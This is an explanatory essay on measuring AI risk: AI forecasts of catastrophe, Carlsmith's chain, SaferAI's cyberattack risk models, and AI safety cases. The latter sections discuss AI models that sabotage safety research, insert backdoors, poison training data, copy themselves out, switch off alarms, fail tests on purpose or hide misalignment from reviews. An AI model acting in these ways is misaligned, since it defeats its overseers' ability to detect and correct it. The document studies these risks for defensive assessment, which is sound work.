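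At launch, the models' forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figure for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' 2%. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). AIRO also includes forecasts that assume AI improves faster than expected. For these, each model assumed a score on the index that it had given a 25% chance of being beaten within six months, and its forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high as before.

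Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds of related questions and repeat them whenever the news changes. But the AIRO median could also move without any news, for example if a new model replaced Opus 5 in the top four. The institute could check for this by running the old and new groups of models on the same day.

The argument for trusting these forecasts is that AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected that the benchmark compares new models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. That objection is fair but matters little, because a live contest gave a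 similar result. In that contest, reported in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin so small that it could easily have been luck. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, which supports AIRO's decision to use only a few strong models.

Some of this success may come from using human judgements well. For some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is itself a forecast by human traders. After adjusting for the number of forecasters tested (527), Dominus (2026) calculated that no entrant had beaten that price. There is no reliable market price for the end of civilisation, because traders who bet on it could not expect to collect their winnings.

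For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models without web access the question from the survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written. The 241 answers may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence. AIRO's four models could share errors in the same way, especially as they come from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

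Good results on ordinary questions show that a model can find relevant facts, start from how often similar things have happened, and avoid overconfidence. An assessor could reasonably use such a model to estimate how many ransomware attacks will hit power companies next year. But an unprecedented catastrophe has no record of similar events, and nobody can correct the forecaster's mistakes along the way. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how quickly accuracy falls on less conventional questions, including conditional ones.

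### Splitting one probability into a chain

Researchers can ask for the probability of each step that would lead to a catastrophe, rather than a single overall probability. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this approach in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Each probability is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened.

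| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand their own situation and match humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making systems that seek power but look useful | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
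| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

A common objection is that chains like this make the estimate too low, because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have already done enormous damage and the world has failed to prevent it, so someone who took this seriously might put the chance of losing control well above 40%. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% more than doubles the result, to about 12%. The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make weapons, so it can't give the total risk from AI.

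Sceptics, by contrast, may find no flaw in any step and still distrust the whole argument, because abstract arguments with many steps often turn out wrong in ways nobody foresaw. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model and, to account for this doubt, lets users combine its result with a rougher estimate based on historical comparisons. If someone gives the chain's 5% three times as much weight as a historical estimate of 1%, the combined figure is 4%. This makes the doubt explicit, but the weights are guesses.

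The chain didn't produce agreement among the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their median result was about 9%, and a curve fitted to their answers implied that one expert in ten would give a probability above 17%. A few were reluctant to accept the steps at all. But a chain shows where people disagree. If two people who say 1% and 10% differ only on how hard it is to make AI systems safe, they know which research might change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea by having experts build branching sets of conditional questions, chosen for how informative the answers would be. SaferAI also asks experts about separate steps for its numerical risk model.

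### Expressing uncertainty without a single probability

All these methods produce a single probability, which can hide how little the expert knows. The simplest remedy is to give a *range*. If the yearly chance of a serious attempt on the power supplier is between 10% and 30%, and the chance that an attempt causes a long outage is between 0.2% and 1%, the yearly risk is between 0.02% and 0.3%. A *probability distribution* also shows which values in the range are more likely, but the assessor may have no evidence for its shape.

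Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends measuring the evidence for and against an event separately. Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, and you don't know what is on the other three. Three figures describe your situation:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side in six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6.
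- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is a best guess. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is reasonable.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Seeing the die's other three sides would close it, but the result of a roll would still be a matter of chance.

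Lohn writes an expert's view as a *confidence triplet* of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die, this is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] and be claiming complete knowledge of the odds. Another might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and be claiming to know almost nothing. In both cases the evidence for catastrophe is one quarter of all the evidence, so both experts report 25%. An official should react to them differently, though, because the first has a settled view and the second is mostly asking for more research.

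An assessor can also adjust for an expert's reliability. Suppose an expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0], but the assessor considers the expert only 30% reliable. Multiplying the first two figures by 0.3 and moving the rest to ignorance gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

Combining experts' estimates is harder. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on whether the experts have separate evidence.

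| Assumption | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence, and the remainder is ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Separate evidence, the remainder is evidence against, and conflict between the experts counts as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but the assessor discards the conflict and rescales the rest (Dempster's rule) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same evidence, which the experts interpret differently (logarithmic pooling) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

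The first row gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is high because two independent reasons for suspicion are stronger than one. In the next two rows, the experts' agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the answer stays between 15% and 20%. It is the safest default because AI experts mostly read the same papers and test results, so their judgments aren't independent.

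Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. Suppose one analyst sees a 99% chance that the next attack will hit a water company and a 1% chance that it will hit a railway, while another sees a 99% chance of a hospital and a 1% chance of a railway. The railway is the only target both consider possible, so combining their estimates with the rule gives it a probability of 100%.

Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes, and also that experts have had far more practice giving accurate probabilities than giving Belief and Plausibility. A Plausibility close to 1 doesn't tell an official how much to spend either, because almost anything is plausible when nobody knows much. Lohn's stronger point is that whenever an expert gives a probability, we should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the power supplier's assessor has little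 evidence either way about whether staff would notice an intruder, running a drill would be more useful than asking five more experts.

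## Building a numerical risk model

A numerical risk model combines test results, records and expert estimates into a figure such as the expected damage per year. The power supplier's event tree was a small one, for a single target. SaferAI has built larger ones for whole classes of cyberattack, such as ransomware attacks on small firms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine of these models. They built each one in six steps:

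1. Define a scenario, with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split the scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that show how capable an AI system is.
5. Estimate how each factor changes when attackers have an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the factors into an estimate of total damage, including its uncertainty.

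### The basic calculation

At the centre of every SaferAI model is a multiplication of four factors. Here it is with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | × 1 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$72 million** | **× 3.6** |

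AI adds $52 million a year in damage, and an assessor will want to know how much of that each factor accounts for. With simple subtraction, the answer depends on the order in which the factors change. If the number of actors rises first, damage goes from $20 million to $24 million, so the new actors seem to account for $4 million. If the number rises last, damage goes from $60 million to $72 million, and they seem to account for $12 million.

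Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 1.2 + ln 1.5 + ln 2 = 0.18 + 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.28 = ln 3.6

Dividing each term by 1.28 attributes about 14% of the rise to more actors, 32% to more attempts and 54% to a higher success rate. Murray and colleagues divide the increases in their models this way. The calculation is a simple case of the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be changed. It is simple because, on a log scale, each factor's contribution is the same in every order.

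The shares explain the rise, but a defender can't decide what to fix from them alone. Halving the number of actors would cut the damage exactly as much as halving the success rate, so the defender also needs to know what each would cost.

### Estimating a baseline

Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios with a track record and those in which they expected AI to help. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This was a sensible use of limited time, but the nine scenarios can't show how often AI helps attackers in general. They also leave out any attack that AI makes possible for the first time.

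The most fully documented scenario is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The model splits the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK. The attackers have to break in, run their software, gain administrator rights, move through the network, encrypt the files and get the victim to pay. The model treats each step as a success or a failure, so it can't easily represent an attack that encrypts only half the files.

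Nobody publishes a count of such attackers. Murray and colleagues started with the affiliates of the main ransomware groups, who carry out attacks with software that the groups supply, and narrowed them down:

| Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight leading ransomware groups | 700 |
| About a third are syndicates of roughly ten people | 200 |
| 40% of those attack firms of this size | 80 |
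| 40% of those both encrypt and steal data | 32 |
| 29% of those break in through software flaws | About 10 |

They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 syndicates. They calculated that ten people could make about 150 attempts a year, compared that with a historical estimate of 350, and settled on 200 per syndicate. Ten syndicates would therefore make 2,000 attempts a year.

The baseline chances for the six steps are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%. Multiplying the first five suggests that about 11% of attempts, or 218 a year, end with encrypted files. If 30% of those victims pay an average of $100,000, the attackers collect about $6.6 million a year. This check is rough because it leaves out the victims' recovery costs and uses the most likely value for every factor.

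Some of the assumptions are uncertain. For example, estimates of the share of attackers who both encrypt and steal data vary widely across the sources that Murray and colleagues consulted. If the true share were 80% instead of 40%, there would be twice as many syndicates and twice as much damage, both with and without AI, so the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it would stay the same. An assessor can therefore be more confident in a model's ratios than in its dollar figures.

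The same problem affects estimates of total cybercrime damage. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the total by 10%, the extra $50 billion would be far smaller than the uncertainty about the baseline.

### From test scores to uplift

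To estimate what attackers could do with a more capable AI system, the risk model needs a measure of capability. Murray and colleagues looked for tests on which AI systems did not yet score near the maximum, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. They considered more than 20 and chose two. One, Cybench, has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. The other, from Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), uses real flaws in 25 open-source systems whose maintainers reward people for reporting them.

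Turning a test result into a single level of capability is awkward. Murray and colleagues ranked the 47 tasks in BountyBench by difficulty, and the best system they knew of solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added up these ranks to get 113. They then treated the system as able to solve every task up to the 14th, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would take the total past 113. The risk model therefore counts easy tasks the system failed as solved, and the three hardest tasks it solved as failed.

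Nine cybersecurity experts then used the IDEA protocol to estimate the uplift for the ransomware scenario. In a typical question, they estimated how likely the attackers were to succeed at one step with an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. SaferAI estimated that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks of work.

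Some experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because joining the business takes money and reputation as well as technical skill. One group, LockBit, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought existing gangs could automate much of their work and attack more often, unless the extra attacks made them easier to catch. Many found it hard to judge from a hacking test whether AI would help persuade victims to pay.

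Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### Networks and random draws

SaferAI represents each scenario as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. Arrows run from the AI system's test score to the factors it influences, so when an analyst sets the score, the network gives the estimate of each factor for that score.

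This is useful because a capable AI system helps with several steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each succeeds 20% of the time with a weak AI system and 80% of the time with a strong one. If attackers are equally likely to have either system, each step succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives the attack a 25% chance of success. The network instead calculates the attack's chance of success separately for each system, which gives 4% and 64%, and averages the two to get 34%.

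The experts are also unsure about each factor. *Monte Carlo sampling* includes that uncertainty in the estimate of total damage. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average damage and how widely the estimates vary.

You can work through a small version by hand. In the invented model without AI, suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the damage per success is equally likely to be $0.5 million or $1.5 million. With 1,000 attempts a year, the four equally likely combinations give totals of $5 million, $15 million, $15 million and $45 million. The average is still $20 million, but the true figure has a one-in-four chance of being more than twice that.

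In each run, Murray and colleagues draw every value from the same expert. Suppose one expert estimates a 2% success rate and $1 million in damage per success, and another estimates 6% and $3 million. Over 1,000 attempts, their estimates give totals of $20 million and $180 million, which average $100 million. Drawing the two values independently would sometimes pair one expert's success rate with the other's damage figure, which would lower the average to $80 million and make the experts' disagreement look smaller than it is.

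### What the cyber study found

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level represents the best systems of late 2025, and the "saturated" level represents a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the tasks in both tests. This is how the estimated risk changed between the baseline and late-2025 AI, using RAND's scale for the attackers:

| Attack | Attacker | Estimated risk |
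|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | OC1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | OC4 | Higher |
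| Sabotage of a large power utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5 | Lower |

The estimated damage was even higher at the saturated level. The largest contributor to the increases varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

The two falls are probably misleading. The AI-generated estimates were based on the assumption that AI tools would sometimes slow skilled attackers down, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which can lower an average by itself. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be from 1 to 40. The study's formula gives an average of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. If the AI-generated estimate raises the most likely number to 11 but narrows the range to between 8 and 14, the average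 falls to 11.

For ransomware against small firms, the human experts' estimates of annual damage rose at each level of AI, and so did their uncertainty. A few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the estimates. SaferAI also found that late-2025 AI raised the success rate mostly by helping attackers gain administrator rights, and little by helping them move between machines. In the power supplier's event tree, AI doubles attackers' chances of moving from the offices to the control network, an assumption that may have been too pessimistic in 2025. Since then, models have taken over all of Zero Energy unaided, so the "state of the art" results are a poor guide to the end of 2026.

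The estimated damage depended more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores. BountyBench may be more informative because its tasks are more realistic. But the five BountyBench tasks the experts considered may also have covered a wider range of difficulty, in which case the finding partly reflects how Murray and colleagues chose the tasks.

The AI-generated probabilities for this scenario were close to the experts', differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The AI-generated estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of what it should be. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the AI-generated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. The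 other eight scenarios rely on AI-generated estimates, so their totals may be far too low.

### Narrow questions or one broad question

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, objected to the method when SaferAI presented it online. Roger thought it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts an AI model, tell them what it can do, and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. Roger also thought that multiplying narrow estimates can omit what matters most. More attackers may join in if attacks become very profitable, companies may spend more on defence if they lose a lot of money, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe.

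Krys, who co-wrote the study, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Experts given one broad question may imagine different attacks without realising it. Splitting the risk into explicit factors shows where they disagree and which factors contribute most to the total. Roger answered that experts who agree on every factor but disagree on the total must be disagreeing about the model itself, which the organisers chose. Asking only about the factors would then hide the most important disagreement.

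In the invented model, AI makes each attempt twice as likely to succeed, so actors earn twice as much per attempt on average. If that attracts 200 actors instead of 120, the annual damage is $120 million, not $72 million. If victims instead improve their defences until only 2% of attempts succeed, the damage from 120 actors falls to $36 million. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and hold defences fixed, so they could miss both effects. Experts can partly correct for the first by allowing for higher profits when they estimate the number of actors, but only if they have a good idea of what the success rate will be.

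Murray and colleagues leave out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That expectation is plausible for a small utility, but less so for a large software company. On BountyBench in May 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI fixed flaws in 90% of tasks and exploited them in 32.5%, according to Stanford CRFM. Claude Code fixed them in 87.5% and exploited them in 57.5%, while the researchers' own agents were about equally good at both. These results are old and don't show how quickly companies would install the fixes, but they are a reason to doubt that AI helps only attackers.

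Roger's argument seems stronger when the aim is to estimate total damage, and Krys acknowledges that the models' static nature is probably their biggest drawback. But a defender who hears only that AI will cause $72 million of damage doesn't learn whether to spend money on catching intruders or on recovering from attacks. The two approaches also work well together, because a large gap between the experts' direct estimate of the total and the total calculated from the factors shows that the model or the experts have missed something.

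GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses both approaches to study malicious software that spreads by itself. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite-level exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year. Experts and forecasters also estimated total annual damage directly, and their median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed this capability was widely available. The survey had a small sample and dates from 2025, before Claude Mythos, so the method is now more useful than the figures.

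### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI hopes to repeat what happened in nuclear safety after WASH-1400, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor accidents. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that the core of a large reactor could melt through those barriers, so regulators had to show that such an accident was unlikely enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, WASH-1400 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

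WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of it in 1979. But its assumptions were explicit, so critics could challenge them one at a time and engineers could improve them. The study also found that much of the danger came from sequences of seemingly minor faults, not from the dramatic failures that had worried regulators most. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began this way. WASH-1400 was therefore useful even though its probabilities were disputed, and probabilistic methods later became central to nuclear regulation.

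The comparison with AI is weaker here because AI risk models have much less data to build on. Engineers know how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, so they can use those rates to calculate the chance of a meltdown that has never happened. In SaferAI's models, the effect of AI on each step is an expert's judgement. Unlike reactors, AI systems also gain new abilities every few months and may look for ways around safety systems.

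These differences give us less reason to trust an AI risk model's total, but writing down its assumptions is still useful because other people can correct them. A cybersecurity company that knows how many ransomware gangs there are can correct SaferAI's figure of 700 affiliates, but it couldn't use that knowledge to correct a rating of "moderate risk".

### What remains unsolved

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the main obstacles to modelling AI risk. One is that the factors in a model are rarely independent. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Increasing the number of factors from 5 to 10 raises the number of pairs that might be related from 10 to 45. Estimating all those relationships could introduce more error than it removes, so a simpler model may be more reliable.

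No set of scenarios covers every possible harm, so the total risk across scenarios may be only a lower bound. That is enough to compare two defences but not to show that an AI system is safe. Baselines are also becoming harder to measure because, as more attackers use AI, researchers will find fewer attacks without it to compare against.

The models are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no records of the AI catastrophes that these models are meant to help prevent. Researchers can still check individual parts. For example, they could run a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps novices at one step of an attack, then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. They can also vary each factor to see which ones change the conclusion. If several models built on different assumptions all rank the same defence first,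 that is a good reason to choose it, even if their estimates of total damage differ.

Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to model than cybercrime. There is no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK that lists the steps, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate how often each step succeeds. The usual method of multiplying a baseline risk also fails, because the baseline without AI is zero and so is any multiple of it. Murray and colleagues point out the same difficulty for cyberattacks that nobody has yet attempted.

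Even counting the actors is difficult, because copies of an AI system may act independently or all behave alike. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to escape oversight. If the copies' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one tries in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all behave alike because they had the same training, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 try at once. The expected number of attempts per year is one in both cases, but the company might be able to contain a single agent and unable to contain 1,000 at once.

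The agents may also learn which actions trigger an alarm and avoid them, and their overseers might then change the alarm. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this feedback directly because its arrows can't form a loop. Using AI models to estimate the probabilities adds a problem that Jackson and colleagues describe as circular. The AI model might share the blind spots of the systems it is assessing, or even have a reason to understate the danger.

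For these reasons, SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, according to Krys. An assessor can still put numbers on a narrow case. Suppose the power supplier's agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, and an alarm gets in its way in 1% of them. If it switches off the alarm in 5% of those cases and staff fail to notice 20% of the time, the supplier should expect one unnoticed incident a year (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2). The supplier can estimate all four numbers from logs and drills. But the calculation would be badly wrong for an agent that behaved well only until it had enough access to stop anyone from switching the alarm back on.

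## Arguing from evidence that a risk is low

The power supplier can estimate how often its agent will switch off an alarm unnoticed, but not how likely the agent is to behave well only until nobody can stop it. For a risk like the second, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and AI companies have started to adopt them.

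### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a *top claim*, which names the system, the setting and the harm. The supplier's might be: "With its current permissions, the agent will not cause a power cut of more than three days." Supporting claims follow, each with its evidence and the conditions under which it lapses. Here is an invented example:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Lapses if |
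|---|---|---|
| The agent can't disconnect more than two districts without an engineer's approval | Testers tried to get around the limit and failed | Anyone gives the agent more access, or installs a new model |
| Engineers refuse harmful requests | They refused 59 of 60 in a test | Requests become too frequent to read carefully |
| Engineers can reconnect two districts by hand within a day | Four drills | The supplier cuts staff |

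This argument holds only if all three supporting claims are true. If the supplier is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only about 86% sure of the whole argument (0.95³). Other arguments need only one of their claims to be true, as when either of two safeguards could prevent a long outage. These arguments are stronger, provided the safeguards share no weakness.

A developer can set conditions for applying its argument to later models, so that it doesn't reuse the argument where it no longer fits. Anthropic (2025) did this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic also left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use so that the argument would carry over more easily to new models.

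A numerical estimate is better than a safety case for comparing two defences or setting a budget, especially if there are good records. A safety case suits a yes-or-no decision about a harm that has never happened, because any number would mostly be a guess and the main question is whether the reasoning is right. The drawback of a safety case is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

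### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report works much like a safety case. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily. The threat is that a model deliberately sabotages an organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, so honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

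1. Doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
2. Undermining particular safety projects
3. Hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. Poisoning the training data of future models
5. Copying itself to outside computers and running there on its own
6. Running inside the company without permission for a long time
7. Undermining research at other large AI developers
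8. Undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected harm that remains after safeguards. It deals separately with harm through other pathways and with misalignment that someone engineered on purpose, then divides the rest in two ways. Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists, and *unknown* otherwise. It is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. It is *context-dependent* if it needs such narrow conditions that testers could plausibly miss it. Unknown misalignment counts only if it is severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. This gives

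Risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

and each of these parts is

Chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic doesn't put numbers on these, but invented ones show how the calculation behaves:

| Part | Chance it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
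| Unknown pervasive | 1% | 1,000 | 60% | 6 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 10% | 100 | 20% | 2 |

Most of the total of 10 comes from the least likely kind of misalignment. If the probability of that kind were 5% instead of 1%, the total would be 34.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that this division is an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so it can't show that any of the numbers are small. Anthropic makes eight claims to show that:

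| Claim | What Anthropic assesses | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Whether unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than claim 3 |
| 5 | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
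| 6 | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Whether the threat modelling is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

The judgement on known misalignment depends on evidence, such as the propensity tests, that models break rules to finish their tasks rather than to pursue their own aims. The judgement that safeguards are likely to work assumes that a model would usually need many attempts to do serious damage, and that monitoring would catch at least one. That is plausible for slow sabotage of research, but much less reassuring for a model that copies itself to outside computers, because one success may be enough. Anthropic makes a separate argument for that case.

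Mowshowitz thinks several of the claims are probably true of current models but disagrees with claims 6 and 7. He argues that if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, Anthropic would have badly misunderstood the model and would have little reason to expect its safeguards to work. That seems right, but whether the safeguards would work matters less than how likely such misalignment is. In the invented numbers, assuming that safeguards prevent nothing in this case raises the total only from 10 to 14.

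The objection to the threat modelling seems more serious, because a developer that lists eight pathways and blocks each of them has shown little about any it didn't list. In a fairer test, outsiders would write new pathways after the safeguards were in place, and the developer would count how many the safeguards stopped.

Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. The misalignment could appear when the model is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving.

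### When finding nothing is reassuring

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Much of the argument is that Anthropic looked for dangerous misalignment and didn't find it, so it probably isn't there. That inference is weaker the more likely Anthropic was to miss misalignment, and strong covert capabilities would make missing it more likely.

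Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Let p be that chance, and let d be the chance that a review would detect the tendency if it existed. If the review finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the new probability is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance that the review would detect the tendency | Probability of the tendency after a clean review |
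|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

When a review finds no sign of the tendency, the probability that the system has it falls by almost nine-tenths if the review would detect it 90% of the time, but hardly changes if the review would detect it only 10% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with this tendency could hide it well, so that a review would catch it only 10% of the time instead of 90%. After a clean review, the probability of a dangerous tendency is 2.8%, and about 70% of that comes from the possibility that the model is good at hiding. If a second review of the same kind also finds nothing, the probability falls only to 1.9%. Better evidence about the model's ability to hide would be more useful than repeating the review, because a repeat mostly rules out models that are bad at hiding, which the first review had already made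 unlikely.

Anthropic's evidence on this comes from tests of whether models can reason without revealing it, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. The models did poorly. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and fail them on purpose. Tools that read a model's internal activity offer some reassurance. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true as models improve. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which supports that expectation.

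Lines of evidence also add less confidence when they all depend on the same claim. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for its judgment that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the odds start even, and each "unlikely" divides them by four while each "somewhat unlikely" halves them, they fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. But suppose the assessor still sees a 10% chance that the models can hide misalignment well enough to make all of this evidence uninformative. In that case the chance of misalignment would stay at 50%, so the overall chance is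 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6%.

The alignment assessment may also be flawed because a developer that knows which tests it will run could end up training models to do well on them without making them safer. Mowshowitz raised this concern, as did Claude when Anthropic asked it to review the argument.

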